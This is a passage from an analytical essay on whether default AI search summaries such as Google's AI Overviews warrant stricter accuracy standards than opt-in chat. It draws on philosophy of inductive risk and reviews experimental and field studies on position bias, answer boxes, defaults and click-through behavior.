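Another argument is that chatbot users haven't accepted the risk of wrong answers, because consenting to a risk requires some idea of how large it is. Someone who opens a chatbot seldom knows how often it is wrong about drug interactions, so opening it isn't informed consent to its errors. Toubia's comments support this argument, although Toubia used them to criticize users. Toubia said that many people know AI answers are right only about 90% of the time but convince themselves that their own question will be among the 90%.

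People reasonably accept many risks without knowing the odds, as when they eat in a restaurant, but they don't agree to worse hygiene by choosing to eat out. AI Mode is also no longer an experiment for volunteers, though its first users had signed up for one that came with a warning.

Another objection is that a lower standard for chat would protect people least when they need it most. In a 2025 document, Google recommended AI Mode for questions that need "further exploration, reasoning, or comparisons", and a question about combining three medicines fits that description better than one about a film's running time. If people bring their most serious questions to chat, mistakes there will do more harm, but it is uncertain whether they do. Sap was worried about health questions in ordinary search, and told Ortiz that the danger is hard to study without knowing what people type into Google.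 Supporters of a placement-based standard could avoid the problem by requiring high accuracy on medical questions everywhere, and somewhat higher accuracy for default answers.

The last objection is that a strict standard withholds answers and may leave readers with something worse. Google already makes this comparison in principle. According to its *AI features and your website*, AI Overviews appear only when Google's systems determine that they are "additive to classic Search". Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Falls Back To Featured Snippets When AI Overviews Don't Generate* (2026) quotes Rajan Patel, Google's vice president of engineering for Search, as saying that Google sometimes substitutes a featured snippet, a short passage that its systems pick out of a web page. Withholding an AI answer can therefore leave readers with another automated selection instead of a list of links. Some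 of these snippets look like AI Overviews, and Patel admitted that the display wasn't clear enough.

But Google controls much of the fallback and can improve it, for instance with the curated crisis resources that Common Sense Media prefers. The objection also applies to chatbots that decline to answer, so it is an argument against excessive strictness wherever an AI answer is displayed.

### Inductive risk

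Philosophers of science have long debated how much evidence somebody needs before asserting something. *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) points out that evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argued that this decision depends on how serious a mistake would be. A scientist should be very sure before declaring that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but can be less sure before declaring that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

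Inductive risk is the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas (2000) takes the term from the philosopher Carl Hempel. Her main example is research on whether dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, cause cancer in laboratory animals. If researchers demand a larger difference between exposed and unexposed animals before they blame the chemical, they will raise fewer false alarms but miss more real dangers. Reducing both kinds of mistake takes a better experiment, such as one with more animals. AI companies face much the same trade-off when they set a threshold.

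Douglas argues that scientists also take inductive risks earlier, when they choose their methods and classify their data. Similarly, Google takes a risk before its model generates any text, when its systems treat a forum post as a good enough source for a health summary.

Some philosophers, including Richard Jeffrey and Ernan McMullin, thought that weighing the consequences of mistakes was a job for the people who apply the science. A related objection is that scientists need only report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide whether that is enough. Rudner replied that reporting a probability means accepting another hypothesis, that the probability is correct. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, considers some criticism of Rudner justified but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers. Douglas answers that people treat scientists'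 statements as authoritative and act on them, so scientists are partly responsible for the foreseeable results of their mistakes.

Google could likewise try to leave the decision to the reader by printing "83% likely to be correct" beside an AI Overview. Rudner's reply matters in practice here, because AI systems often misjudge their own accuracy and the 83% could itself be wrong. AI Overviews also normally present claims without probabilities, so by displaying an Overview, Google has already decided for the reader that the evidence is good enough.

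Inductive risk mainly supports basing the required reliability on the stakes. The drug and the belt buckles differ in how much harm a mistake would do, and Rudner's argument doesn't depend on whether anybody asked the scientist for the result. Placement can matter indirectly, through the authority that Douglas discusses. If people treat a claim as settled because it sits at the top of a search page, a mistake there will do more damage.

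Placement may also affect how much a company knows about its readers' values. John (2019), in *Epistemic risk paternalism*, discusses scientists who use values their audience does not share to decide what risk of error to accept. A patient can tell a chatbot that they would rather put up with pain than take any chance of bleeding, and the chatbot can answer more cautiously. An AI Overview is often based on only a few typed words, so Google has to decide what risk is acceptable for people who may disagree. This is a fairly weak reason for caution with default answers, because few chatbot users volunteer such preferences and a strict threshold also imposes Google's caution on readers who would be happy with a good guess.

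### Two test cases

When Common Sense Media's testers searched for the current number one on the Billboard Artist 100, a weekly ranking of musicians, an AI Overview named the wrong artist. All the arguments for a higher standard apply, because the testers had not requested an AI answer, it had Google's authority behind it, Google chose to display it, and a child could easily have believed it. But the mistake would do most readers almost no harm. A standard based on placement alone would require as much certainty here as for an AI Overview about warfarin, and Google would have to withhold many useful answers to prevent trivial mistakes.

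Suppose someone who takes warfarin asks a chatbot how much ibuprofen they can take for a bad back. They chose the chatbot, they know it is an AI, and they could have searched instead, so a placement-based standard might accept more doubt about the answer. But a wrong answer could cause internal bleeding, and the choice to open an app does not seem to justify accepting more of that risk.

In a similar case from Common Sense Media's tests, a series of searches suggested an eating disorder. AI Overviews then gave dosage guidance for a laxative, while AI Mode told the tester to take no more of it and get emergency care. If AI Mode had given the dosage, the tester's decision to use AI Mode would have been a poor excuse. Accuracy alone would not have been enough, because a dose that is correct for most adults can be dangerous for the person asking.

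In both cases the stakes seem to matter more than the placement. But the cases differ in both stakes and placement, so they can't show that placement is irrelevant. A fairer test is to ask the same ibuprofen question in both places. The stakes are then equal, and the arguments from choice and trust could still justify a somewhat higher standard for the AI Overview, especially if people read it less critically.

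### Raising one standard or lowering the other

A company can hold default answers to a higher standard than chat by raising the standard for default answers or by lowering it for chat. Suppose that, before anyone considers placement, the right threshold for a question about warfarin is 91%. The company could raise the threshold for AI Overviews to 95% and leave chat at 91%, or leave AI Overviews at 91% and lower chat to 85%. Only the second plan would let through more mistakes than a 91% threshold for both.

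The arguments from choice, trust, responsibility and vulnerability are reasons to protect readers of default answers more, not to protect chatbot users less. To justify a lower threshold for chat, a company would need another reason, such as evidence that chatbot users catch more mistakes or lose more when they get no answer. Someone can therefore consistently want a higher standard for AI Overviews and oppose a lower one for chat. Common Sense Media's position is similar because it is especially critical of features that people can't turn off but holds AI Mode to the same 95% in a crisis.

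### How Google describes its own bar

Google has described its standard in several ways. Responding to an outside accuracy test, a spokesperson told Ortiz that AI Overviews "clear the same high-quality bar that we have for all our Search features". This suggests a uniform standard but doesn't specify whether it applies to the testing process, average accuracy, or confidence in each answer. The 2025 document emphasizes the testing process. Google's *AI Overviews: About last week* (2024) instead puts the accuracy of AI Overviews "on par with" that of featured snippets, without giving a figure for either. Featured snippets are also a default placement, so the comparison doesn't show whether AI Overviews meet a higher standard than chat.

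Elsewhere, Google has based its standard on the stakes. It has stricter rules for sources on health and money, and the 2025 document says AI Overviews may not appear for breaking news, where accuracy depends on up-to-the-minute information. Google also used placement to defend AI Mode's early mistakes, but never suggested that opting in removed the need for a threshold. It said AI Mode would generally return ordinary search results when confidence in an answer was low.

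AI Mode is now a regular Search feature, so the spokesperson's statement implies that it and AI Overviews meet the same standard. In Common Sense Media's crisis tests, however, AI Mode did considerably better. At the time, people in crisis got the safer response more often from AI Mode, which they had to choose, than from AI Overviews, which appeared by default. Google told the organization that it had since made changes to address some of the test prompts.

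## Laboratory experiments on position and presentation

Several arguments for a higher standard assume that people question an answer less when it appears at the top of a search page. Researchers began testing a version of this idea long before AI Overviews existed, by rearranging search results and watching what people did. Their experiments provide good evidence that position affects what people look at and click, and weaker evidence that it affects what they believe. Little evidence suggests that people are more careful in a chat.

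### Swapping Google's top two links

Position bias is the tendency to look at, click and trust higher-placed items more than their quality warrants. It is hard to detect on an ordinary results page because the top link is often the best one, so someone who clicks it may be trusting Google's ranking or may have judged the link on its merits.

In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), Joachims, Granka and colleagues separated these explanations by changing the order of the search results. They gave Cornell University students ten questions to answer, starting from Google. Half asked for a particular web page, such as the homepage of Michael Jordan the statistician, and half asked for a fact, such as who discovered the first modern antibiotic. An eye tracker recorded which results the students looked at.

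In the first phase, 34 students used Google's normal ranking. They looked at the first and second results almost equally often but clicked the first far more. The team then divided another 22 students into three groups. One group got the normal ranking, one got the top two results in swapped order, and one got the whole page in reverse order. None of the students suspected manipulation. The eye tracker produced usable data for only 16 of the 22, five or six per group.

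Five judges who had not taken part ranked the results by how promising the short descriptions looked. The table covers the pages where a student clicked exactly one of the top two links.

| Judges' opinion | Normal order: clicked first link / second link | Swapped order: clicked first link / second link |
|---|---|---|
| First link better | 19 / 1 | 15 / 1 |
| Second link better | 5 / 2 | 10 / 7 |
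| Equally good | 9 / 1 | 11 / 3 |

In the swapped group, students chose the better link 15 times out of 16 when it came first but only 7 times out of 17 when it came second. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2007) calculated in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* that a gap this large would arise by chance about three times in a thousand if position made no difference. The bottom row may be the simplest evidence. When the judges saw no difference in quality, students in the two groups chose the first link 20 times and the second link 4 times.

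Students still favored the first position when the swap put Google's first choice in second place. This rules out another explanation for their preference, that on Google's own pages the first link might be much better than the second when it is better and only slightly worse when it is worse. That pattern would make the preference reasonable, but the swap should upset it.

Participants did notice quality, though. When the whole page was in reverse order, they clicked less often, and the average position of the links they clicked moved down the page, from 2.66 to 4.03. This only partly made up for the bad ranking, because the links they chose were still less relevant on average.

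The normal and swapped groups together had only 11 students with usable eye-tracking data, and the statistical test treats every results page as a separate observation, even when the same student saw several. Clicking a result also doesn't show that a student believed it. The 2005 paper concluded that students had "substantial trust" in Google's ranking, while the 2007 article concluded only that position influenced clicks and called trust a conjecture. *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (2023) gives two possible reasons why people click high results, which are that they want to save effort or that they take a high rank as a sign of expertise. Only the second would make readers more likely to believe an AI Overview because of its position, though the first might still stop them from checking it.

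Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues (2007), in *In Google we trust*, reported that students' choices were "strongly biased" toward higher links even when the descriptions were less relevant. Students given a worse ranking examined it more closely but still succeeded less often. This study is probably not independent confirmation of the earlier experiment. The two teams largely overlap, and the Cornell Daily Sun's *Cornell U Study Reveals Students Trust in Google* (2007) describes 22 Cornell undergraduates given ten questions each, which matches the earlier experiment's second phase.

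A separate group, Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski, repeated the experiment in Germany in 2016 with 25 students and different questions. Their paper, *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, reports that Google's top result received about 80% of first clicks in its normal place, 55% in second place and still about half when it came last. Position influenced where students looked more than relevance did, but relevance had much more influence on what they clicked.

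The German students may have been unusually good searchers, since most were studying library science or related subjects. They also rated the relevance of the results after each task, so they may have given higher ratings to links they had already chosen, though Schultheiß and colleagues consider this method better than using outside judges. Both experiments suggest that a high position reliably attracts attention, but that its effect on what people choose depends on who is searching. This matters for AI Overviews because a reader can take in the answer by looking at it, without clicking on anything.

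### How rankings change opinions

Other experiments measured opinions before and after a search. *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (Epstein and Robertson, 2015) reports five experiments with 4,556 people in the United States and India. It found that biased rankings could shift the voting preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more.

Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all?*, used much the same method on topics other than elections. They recruited 1,137 Americans without strong opinions on the topic. Participants read a short summary of each side, chose the one they favored, and then spent up to 15 minutes using an imitation of Google with 30 real web pages. One group got the pages favoring one side first, another got the opposite order, and a control group got a mixed order. Everyone then chose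 a side again.

The number of people who favored the promoted side rose by 25.0% when the topic was whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous, by 30.9% for fracking, and by 17.8% for whether people are born gay. These increases are relative to the number who favored that side before searching. In the first experiment, that number rose from 124 to 155 of the 246 people who saw biased rankings, or from 50% to 63%, an increase of 13 percentage points.

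Since everyone had access to the same pages, the order must have caused the difference between the groups. But the order also changed what people were likely to read. Someone who opened only the first four results in a biased ranking would have read four pages arguing for the same side, and those pages could have persuaded them even if they didn't trust top results more than others. The experiments are therefore better evidence that position determines which arguments people read than that people find a claim more believable because it comes first.

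Epstein and Li count several full or partial replications of the 2015 result, but their own replication isn't independent, because Epstein also led the original research. Both studies chose people who were easy to persuade and measured their opinions immediately after the search. The shifts would probably be smaller among people who already had a view or who heard opposing arguments in the following weeks.

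Noticing the bias didn't necessarily protect people. In an experiment from the 2015 study with more than 2,000 Americans, the 8.6% who noticed it shifted further toward the favored candidate, on average, than the rest did. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, from Epstein's group, offers a possible explanation for the power of rankings. Most searches are for simple facts, and the right answer is almost always at the top, so people learn to trust high results even when a question has no simple answer. If that is right, the habit people learned from older search results would lead them to trust AI Overviews more. The experiments on rankings are consistent with this explanation, but they would have the same results if people just read the first few pages they found.

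### A single answer above the results

Google introduced answer boxes, now called featured snippets, in 2014. In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested whether one of these boxes could change votes. Their American participants read about Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, who had competed to be prime minister of Australia in 2010, and then searched for more information.

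In the first experiment, all 421 participants saw search results biased toward one candidate. About half also saw an answer box supporting the same candidate, with wording such as "Julia Gillard is the better candidate." The number of votes for the favored candidate rose by 44.1% without the box and 48.7% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But people who saw the box clicked on fewer results (3.35 on average, compared with 4.25), though they didn't spend significantly less time searching.

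In the second experiment, 177 people saw balanced search results. Votes hardly changed among those who saw no answer box, but votes for the favored candidate rose by 38.6% among those who saw one. A single biased answer can evidently have a large effect when the results below it favor neither candidate.

That figure warrants caution because the box told people which candidate was better, which is much blunter than a typical AI Overview. The box also had no significant effect on how much people liked or trusted the candidates. Participants who knew almost nothing about Australian politics may have taken it as a hint about how to vote, or guessed what the researchers were looking for, without forming much of an opinion.

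The two experiments also produced opposite results about awareness of bias. Among people who saw a box, those who noticed bias shifted more than the others in the first experiment (76.9% compared with 40.7%) but much less in the second (12.5% compared with 44.4%). Only 23 people noticed it in the second experiment, and Epstein and colleagues could not randomly assign people to notice it or not. It is too early to conclude that noticing a slanted summary protects readers from it.

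For AI Overviews, perhaps the most worrying case is a false summary above accurate results. Neither experiment covers it, because the box either agreed with the results or appeared above a balanced set. Both also compared results with a box to results without one, so they can't separate the effect of putting the box at the top from the effect of showing it at all.

### AI summaries at the top, in the middle and absent

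A later experiment, *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), did vary the position. In April 2025, Xu, Dash and colleagues (a different team from the Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery who audited AI Overviews) recruited 2,004 American adults, chosen to match the population in age, sex and political affiliation. Each person saw an imitation search page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food.

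Every page had the same 12 results for its topic, in random order. Four emphasized benefits, four emphasized harms, and four were neutral. About a fifth of the participants saw only these results. The others also saw an AI summary of about 100 words, either at the top of the page or in the middle. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote each summary from the same results, with instructions to mention only the benefits or only the harms. The summaries therefore added no new information to the page.

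Participants then rated the product or practice, their intention to use it, and their support for a related policy, all on six-point scales. The table shows how many points each average moved toward the summary's position. An asterisk marks differences that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

| Outcome | Benefit summary vs. no summary | Harm summary vs. no summary | Benefit summary: top vs. middle | Harm summary: top vs. middle |
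|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude | 0.38* | 0.40* | 0.15 | 0.26* |
| Intention | 0.15 | 0.35* | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Policy support | 0.06 | 0.34* | −0.03 | 0.10 |

Including a summary had a significant overall effect on all three outcomes, but for intentions and policy support, most of the effect came from the summaries about harms. Moving the summary from the middle to the top had a significant overall effect only on attitudes.

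Xu and colleagues express the size of these effects as partial eta squared, the share of the variation in people's answers that a factor accounts for after setting aside the variation explained by the other factors in the analysis. Those other factors were the topic, how familiar people were with it, and how much they trusted AI in general. For attitudes, partial eta squared was .052 for presence and .004 for placement, so placement accounted for only about 0.4% of the remaining variation. For intentions and policy support, it was .002 and .001, neither of them significant.

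The effects of presence and placement are easier to compare in attitude points. A summary shifted attitudes by about 0.4 points on average, and placing it at the top rather than in the middle added about 0.2 points. Comparing .052 for presence with .004 for placement misleadingly makes placement look 13 times less important. The figure for presence is large partly because the test covered benefit summaries, harm summaries and no summary together, and the two kinds of summary pushed people in opposite directions, leaving their average attitudes nearly 0.8 points apart.

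Combining these averages, we estimate that a benefit summary shifted attitudes by about 0.45 points at the top and 0.30 in the middle, while a harm summary shifted them by about 0.53 and 0.27. So the top position may have increased the effect of a benefit summary by half and doubled that of a harm summary. These estimates are rough. The extra shift from the top position could plausibly be zero for benefit summaries and anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.46 points for harm summaries.

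The study found no significant effect on intentions, but there may have been a small one. The researchers planned the sample to detect differences of at least 0.2 standard deviations between groups, and the observed differences in intentions were about half that size or less. The evidence for the effect on attitudes is only moderately strong. If there were no real effect, a result at least this large would occur about 2% of the time, the researchers tested three outcomes, and their final analysis differed slightly from the one they had registered in advance.

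Placement did not significantly affect how much people said they trusted the summary, how useful they found it, or whether they would turn the feature off. If the effect on attitudes is real, people may not realize that position is influencing them, and a company that relied on user ratings might miss the effect too.

### The static page and the one-sided summaries

Participants in Xu and colleagues' experiment couldn't click on the results. They hadn't typed the question either, and many may not have cared about the answer. The study, including the questionnaire, took a median of four and a half minutes. Someone who cared whether raw milk was safe might open several pages and discover that the summary had left out the risks, which would reduce the summary's influence.

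Placement could also matter more in a real search. The researchers told participants to browse the page, so many of them probably reached a summary in the middle. An ordinary searcher who finds an answer at the top may never scroll that far. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how position affects people who have seen the summary than of how it affects whether they see it. Experiments that use a browser extension to alter real Google pages can avoid some of these problems.

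The one-sided summaries are a bigger limitation for the question of accuracy. They made it easy to measure which way people's attitudes moved, but they also meant that the experiment measured the effect of slant. A summary that lists only the benefits of raw milk can mislead people even if every sentence in it has some basis. An AI Overview that gives both sides might not shift average attitudes.

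The results also can't show whether people resisted the more misleading summaries. Benefit and harm summaries shifted attitudes by almost the same amount, but these averages combine all four topics, and the better-supported side depends on the topic. The harms of raw milk are better established than its benefits, while the reverse is arguably true of fluoridated water at normal levels. The similar averages therefore don't show that readers accept good and bad information equally.

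Benefit summaries had more influence on the attitudes and intentions of people who knew less about the topic, but this pattern did not appear for harm summaries. People often search for things they know little about, so an AI Overview may most influence the readers who most need it.

### Whether conversation makes people more careful

Anderl and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, found that people judge information to be more credible when it is presented conversationally. This effect could cancel out some or all of any extra care people take because they chose to ask a chatbot. A company might defend a lower standard for chat by saying that people who choose to ask a question will think harder about the reply, but the available experiments don't support that claim.

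In the third answer bot experiment, Epstein and colleagues had 1,138 Americans ask an imitation of Amazon's Alexa about two other Australian politicians, Scott Morrison and Bill Shorten. Participants chose from a list of ten questions and heard spoken replies. The number of votes for the favored candidate again rose, by 43.8% after one biased answer, 59.5% after four and 65.8% after six. In the control groups, votes changed by about 7% at most.

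These participants had requested each answer, in that they picked the question, and they were still easy to influence. The 43.8% increase after one answer is slightly larger than the 38.6% that an answer box produced. The difference doesn't prove that people trust a voice assistant more than a search page, because the two experiments used different candidates and wording, and the people listening to the assistant had no search results to compare its answers with. However, a chat typically lacks such alternatives too.

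The two versions of each reply were nearly identical, but with the candidates' names swapped. For example, one group heard that Morrison wanted closer relations with the United States while Shorten wanted more trade with Russia and China, and another group heard the reverse. At least one version had to be wrong, but participants had no way to tell which.

Mayerhofer, Capra and Elsweiler (2025), in *Blending Queries and Conversations*, gave 22 participants health questions and an interface that combined web search with an AI chat, and asked them to think aloud as they worked. Participants often misplaced their trust in both tools, but particularly in the chat, which impressed them with its ease of use and "seemingly perfect answers". They became more confident even when their results were incorrect.

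This is useful evidence about how people behave when both options are available, but participants chose which to use, and their confidence and trust before the task influenced that choice. They might have turned to the chat for questions they already found difficult, or because they were inclined to trust it, so the difference may not be due to the chat itself. With only 22 participants, it would also be hard to measure how large the difference is.

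A fairer test would randomly assign people to see the same AI answer in one of the two formats. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) describes a large experiment that comes close. One group saw AI-written answers and knew that AI had written them. Another group, of 842 people, saw AI-written answers laid out like a Google featured snippet, and the researchers told them that the answers were not from AI.

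This design changes both the layout and the label, so either could explain a difference in trust between the groups. The snippet group also differed from readers of AI Overviews, who see a label saying that AI wrote the answer. To isolate the effect of placement, both groups would need the same information about who wrote the answer. For one group to represent chat users, its participants would need to be able to ask their own questions and follow up on the replies.

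### Reliance on right and wrong answers

The reliability threshold would rise if placement made people more likely to rely on wrong answers relative to right ones, but none of the position experiments measured this. The Cornell and German studies recorded clicks on relevant and irrelevant links, but a relevant link can lead to a false claim. The voting experiments had no right answer, and Xu and colleagues measured attitudes toward contested topics. All these results are consistent with a top position making people somewhat more likely to believe everything, or with it mainly stopping them from noticing mistakes.

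The measurement isn't difficult. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes an experiment on whether a chatbot's warmth affects how people use its answers. For each question, the researchers recorded whether the chatbot was right and whether the participant chose the same answer. They also counted how many AI-related web pages the participant visited. Data like these can be used to calculate how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. A study of placement would collect the same data but vary where the answer appears instead of how warm it sounds.

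An experiment comparing chats with AI Overviews would need many participants. Suppose each person sees one answer, right or wrong, in one of the two formats, and people accept about half of the answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the overview raises acceptance of wrong answers by ten percentage points more than it raises acceptance of right ones, researchers would need roughly 800 people in each of the four groups, or about 3,100 in total. That is about 50% more than Xu and colleagues recruited. Showing each person several answers would reduce the number. The researchers would also have to let some participants open the chat by choice, because assigning everyone to a format removes the decision to open the chat, which is supposed to make users more careful.

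## Field evidence on defaults and clicks

Field studies follow people through their ordinary browsing, where they search for their own reasons and can leave at any time, whereas laboratory participants read pages that researchers prepared. Some field studies measure whether people keep a default service, and others measure what people do when an AI Overview appears. None recorded whether the answers were right, so they provide only indirect evidence about misplaced belief.

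### Why people keep a default

The default effect is people's tendency to keep an option that somebody else set in advance. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, discuss three explanations. Changing the option takes effort. People may take the default as a recommendation from whoever set it, which the paper calls endorsement. They may see it as the status quo, something they already have and would lose by switching. Another explanation is inattention, meaning that people never consider the choice. Someone might leave AI summaries on in their phone's notifications for any of these reasons.

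Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 results from 35 articles, covering 73,675 people. Each result compared an opt-out arrangement, where the option applies unless people refuse it, with an opt-in arrangement, where it applies only if they ask for it. Opt-out arrangements raised uptake by an average of 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), or about 27 percentage points for yes-or-no choices. The results varied widely. Ten of the 58 were not statistically significant, and in two the default reduced uptake. Defaults worked better for consumer choices than for environmental ones, and better when people saw them as a recommendation or as the status quo.

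Time pressure may also affect how strong a default is. In *The Limits of Defaults*, White et al. (2021) reported four experiments in which defaults had little or no advantage when people took longer to decide. Most people search in a hurry, so a default would probably be fairly strong in search.

Averages like these can be too high if researchers publish only the studies that find an effect. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this and found, if anything, the reverse. One method suggested that eight results with larger effects were missing, and including them would raise the average to 0.80. But they warned that a second test is unreliable when results vary this much.

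The question came up again in 2022 in a dispute about nudges, which are changes to how a choice is presented that leave every option open. Mertens and colleagues pooled more than 200 studies in *The effectiveness of nudging* and estimated an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Maier and colleagues replied in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* that the same data gave an average of only 0.04 after that adjustment. Both figures combine defaults with other nudges, such as reminders and labels, so an average near zero wouldn't mean that defaults do nothing, but it is a reason to suspect that the true average for defaults is below 0.68.

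### Changing people's search engine

In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) tested search engine defaults directly. They recruited 2,354 American desktop users, 96% of whom searched mostly on Google, and recorded their searches with a browser extension.

One group had to choose a default search engine and got help setting it up. Only 1.2% of the Google users in this group chose Bing, so hardly any of them had stayed with Google just because switching was a nuisance.

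The researchers offered another group $10 to make Bing their default for two days, and 81% accepted. After the two days they got no further instructions or money. Two months later, Bing's share among those who had accepted was still 46%. When asked why, 38% of the people who had kept Bing said they preferred it, while 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or were too lazy to. From these and other results, Allcott and colleagues estimated that the effort of switching was negligible but that 34% of users were persistently inattentive.

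The experiment measured which service people use, not what they believe. Someone can leave Bing as the default for months and still doubt much of what it displays. Even endorsement, the explanation closest to trust, is about whether a service is a sensible choice, not whether a particular sentence about warfarin is true.

Default effects are more useful for judging remedies and what continued use proves. Many people who would prefer to do without AI Overviews would probably never touch an off switch if Google added one, and many who would like the summaries might never turn them on if Google made them opt-in. For the same reason, the fact that billions of people still see AI Overviews is weak evidence that they have accepted the risk of mistakes.

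Allcott and colleagues also tested whether lower quality drives people away. The extension reversed the order of Bing's ordinary results for some of the people paid to try Bing. These users rated the results as less relevant, but Bing's share fell by only 3.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The true drop could plausibly be between zero and about 9 points. This casts some doubt on the idea that competition will force search companies to be accurate, although the study tested badly ordered links rather than false answers. The participants were also better educated and richer than the average American, and the study did not cover phones, where changing a default may be harder.

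### Hiding AI Overviews for two weeks

*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports the most informative field experiment on AI Overviews so far. Agarwal and Sen recruited Americans through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser. Their browsing history for the previous 20 days had to include at least 10 visits to Google and at least 25 different websites, which excluded people who used the computer mainly for paid surveys. According to the trade publication PPC Land, which covered the paper's June revision, 3,710 people started the screening and 1,065 entered the study.

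All participants installed a Chrome extension that recorded their searches and clicks for two weeks in January and February 2026. The researchers randomly assigned 396 people to ordinary Google Search, 374 to a version without AI Overviews, and 295 to AI Mode. For the second group, the extension removed any overview Google produced and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Over 95% of people in each of the first two groups said they had noticed no change or weren't sure.

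The extension also recorded which searches triggered an overview, even when it was hidden. The researchers could therefore compare these searches between the group that saw the overviews and the group that didn't. Searches that triggered no overview served as a check, since the extension changed nothing on those pages.

| Searches by the two groups | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
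| Overview triggered: clicks per search (June) | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Overview triggered: searches without a click (June) | 73% | 54% |
| Overview at the top: clicks per search (April) | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Overview lower down: clicks per search (April) | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| No overview triggered: clicks per search (April) | 0.63 | 0.66 |

The clicks in the table are visits to outside websites through unpaid links, including links inside the overview. Agarwal (2026) reports in *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* that overviews cut these clicks by 39.8% and raised searches without a click by 34.5%, both in relative terms. Out of every 100 searches that triggered an overview, 54 would have ended without a click anyway, and the overview added about 19 more. The other 27 still led to an outside website.

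This is strong evidence that AI Overviews reduce clicks. The groups did not differ significantly in searches without an overview, so they don't seem to have had different clicking habits. In *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, Agarwal and Sen told Seufert that they swapped the groups after two weeks, among people who kept the extension, and got consistent results. In their registered plan, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026), they aimed for about 1,500 participants. They fell well short, but they had also estimated in the plan that about 125 people per group would be enough to detect a change of five percentage points.

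At the end, both groups rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of its information and the ease of finding it at around 4 out of 5, with no measurable difference between the groups. Agarwal cautioned in the interview with Seufert that people might have enjoyed a small convenience at the time and forgotten it two weeks later.

These ratings also can't show whether the summaries were accurate. Someone wrongly told that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin would probably be as satisfied at first as someone correctly told that the combination raises the risk of bleeding.

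### When the overview is lower on the page

Google put more than 80% of the overviews in the experiment above everything else on the page, and the rest further down. Agarwal and Sen had planned in advance to compare the two positions. Hiding an overview at the top raised clicks from 0.32 to 0.60 per search, while hiding one lower down made almost no difference (0.68 and 0.69).

This doesn't prove that moving an overview down the page would bring the clicks back, because Google decided where each one went. Random assignment makes it fair to compare shown and hidden overviews in the same position, but searches with a top overview may differ from searches with a lower one in many other ways. Even when the overview was hidden, people clicked less often on searches where it would have appeared at the top (0.60) than on those where it would have appeared lower (0.69).

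For example, Google may place the overview lower when it expects people to want a particular website. Somebody looking for their bank's login page will click through to it wherever the summary appears. The June revision provides some support for this explanation. PPC Land reports that hiding overviews added 0.26 clicks per search when people wanted information, but had no detectable effect when they were looking for a specific site or trying to buy something. The estimates for those last two kinds of search are less precise because there were fewer of them.

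To isolate the effect of position, the extension would have to move the same overview up or down at random, as Xu, Dash and colleagues did with summaries on their imitation search page. Even if position explained the whole difference, the reason might be that people never scrolled far enough to see the lower overviews, in which case those overviews could neither have replaced clicks nor misled anyone.

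### People sent to AI Mode

The extension redirected the remaining 295 participants to AI Mode every time they searched. They dropped out at a much higher rate than participants in the other groups. Some uninstalled the extension, and others installed another that forced Google to return plain links. The people who stayed were probably those who minded AI Mode least, so Agarwal and Sen treat the results as exploratory.

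Those who stayed in the AI Mode group clicked through to outside websites 0.36 times per search, compared with 0.53 in the ordinary group across all searches. The real gap may be larger, because the researchers counted an AI Mode conversation with several questions as one search. The AI Mode group also rated Google more than a point lower on overall satisfaction and on the quality of information, and the dropouts would probably have rated it even lower. This shows that the survey could detect a large change in people's experience, so the lack of a difference between the other two groups is somewhat more convincing.

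These participants had not chosen AI Mode. The experiment made this conversational product their default, and many people disliked it. People who open AI Mode by choice might be happier with it and might also click more or less often. The results therefore can't show whether choosing a chat makes readers more careful. But they don't support the assumption that chat users will open more outside pages to compensate for a lower standard of reliability.

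### Pew's browsing data

The experiment fits earlier data from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), which analyzed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. These adults clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the summary on 1% of visits to pages with one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary and 16% of visits to pages without one.

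Pew's data is weaker evidence about cause and effect because it compares different searches. Only 8% of one- or two-word searches produced a summary, compared with 60% of searches that began with a question word. Someone who types a website's name wants to visit it, while someone who asks when a film came out may need only a date.

The study also had measurement problems. Pew repeated people's searches in April and recorded whether a summary appeared then, rather than observing the results pages they had originally seen. It inferred clicks from the next web address each person visited. It counted a session as over if someone left the browser for five seconds, though they may not have finished looking.

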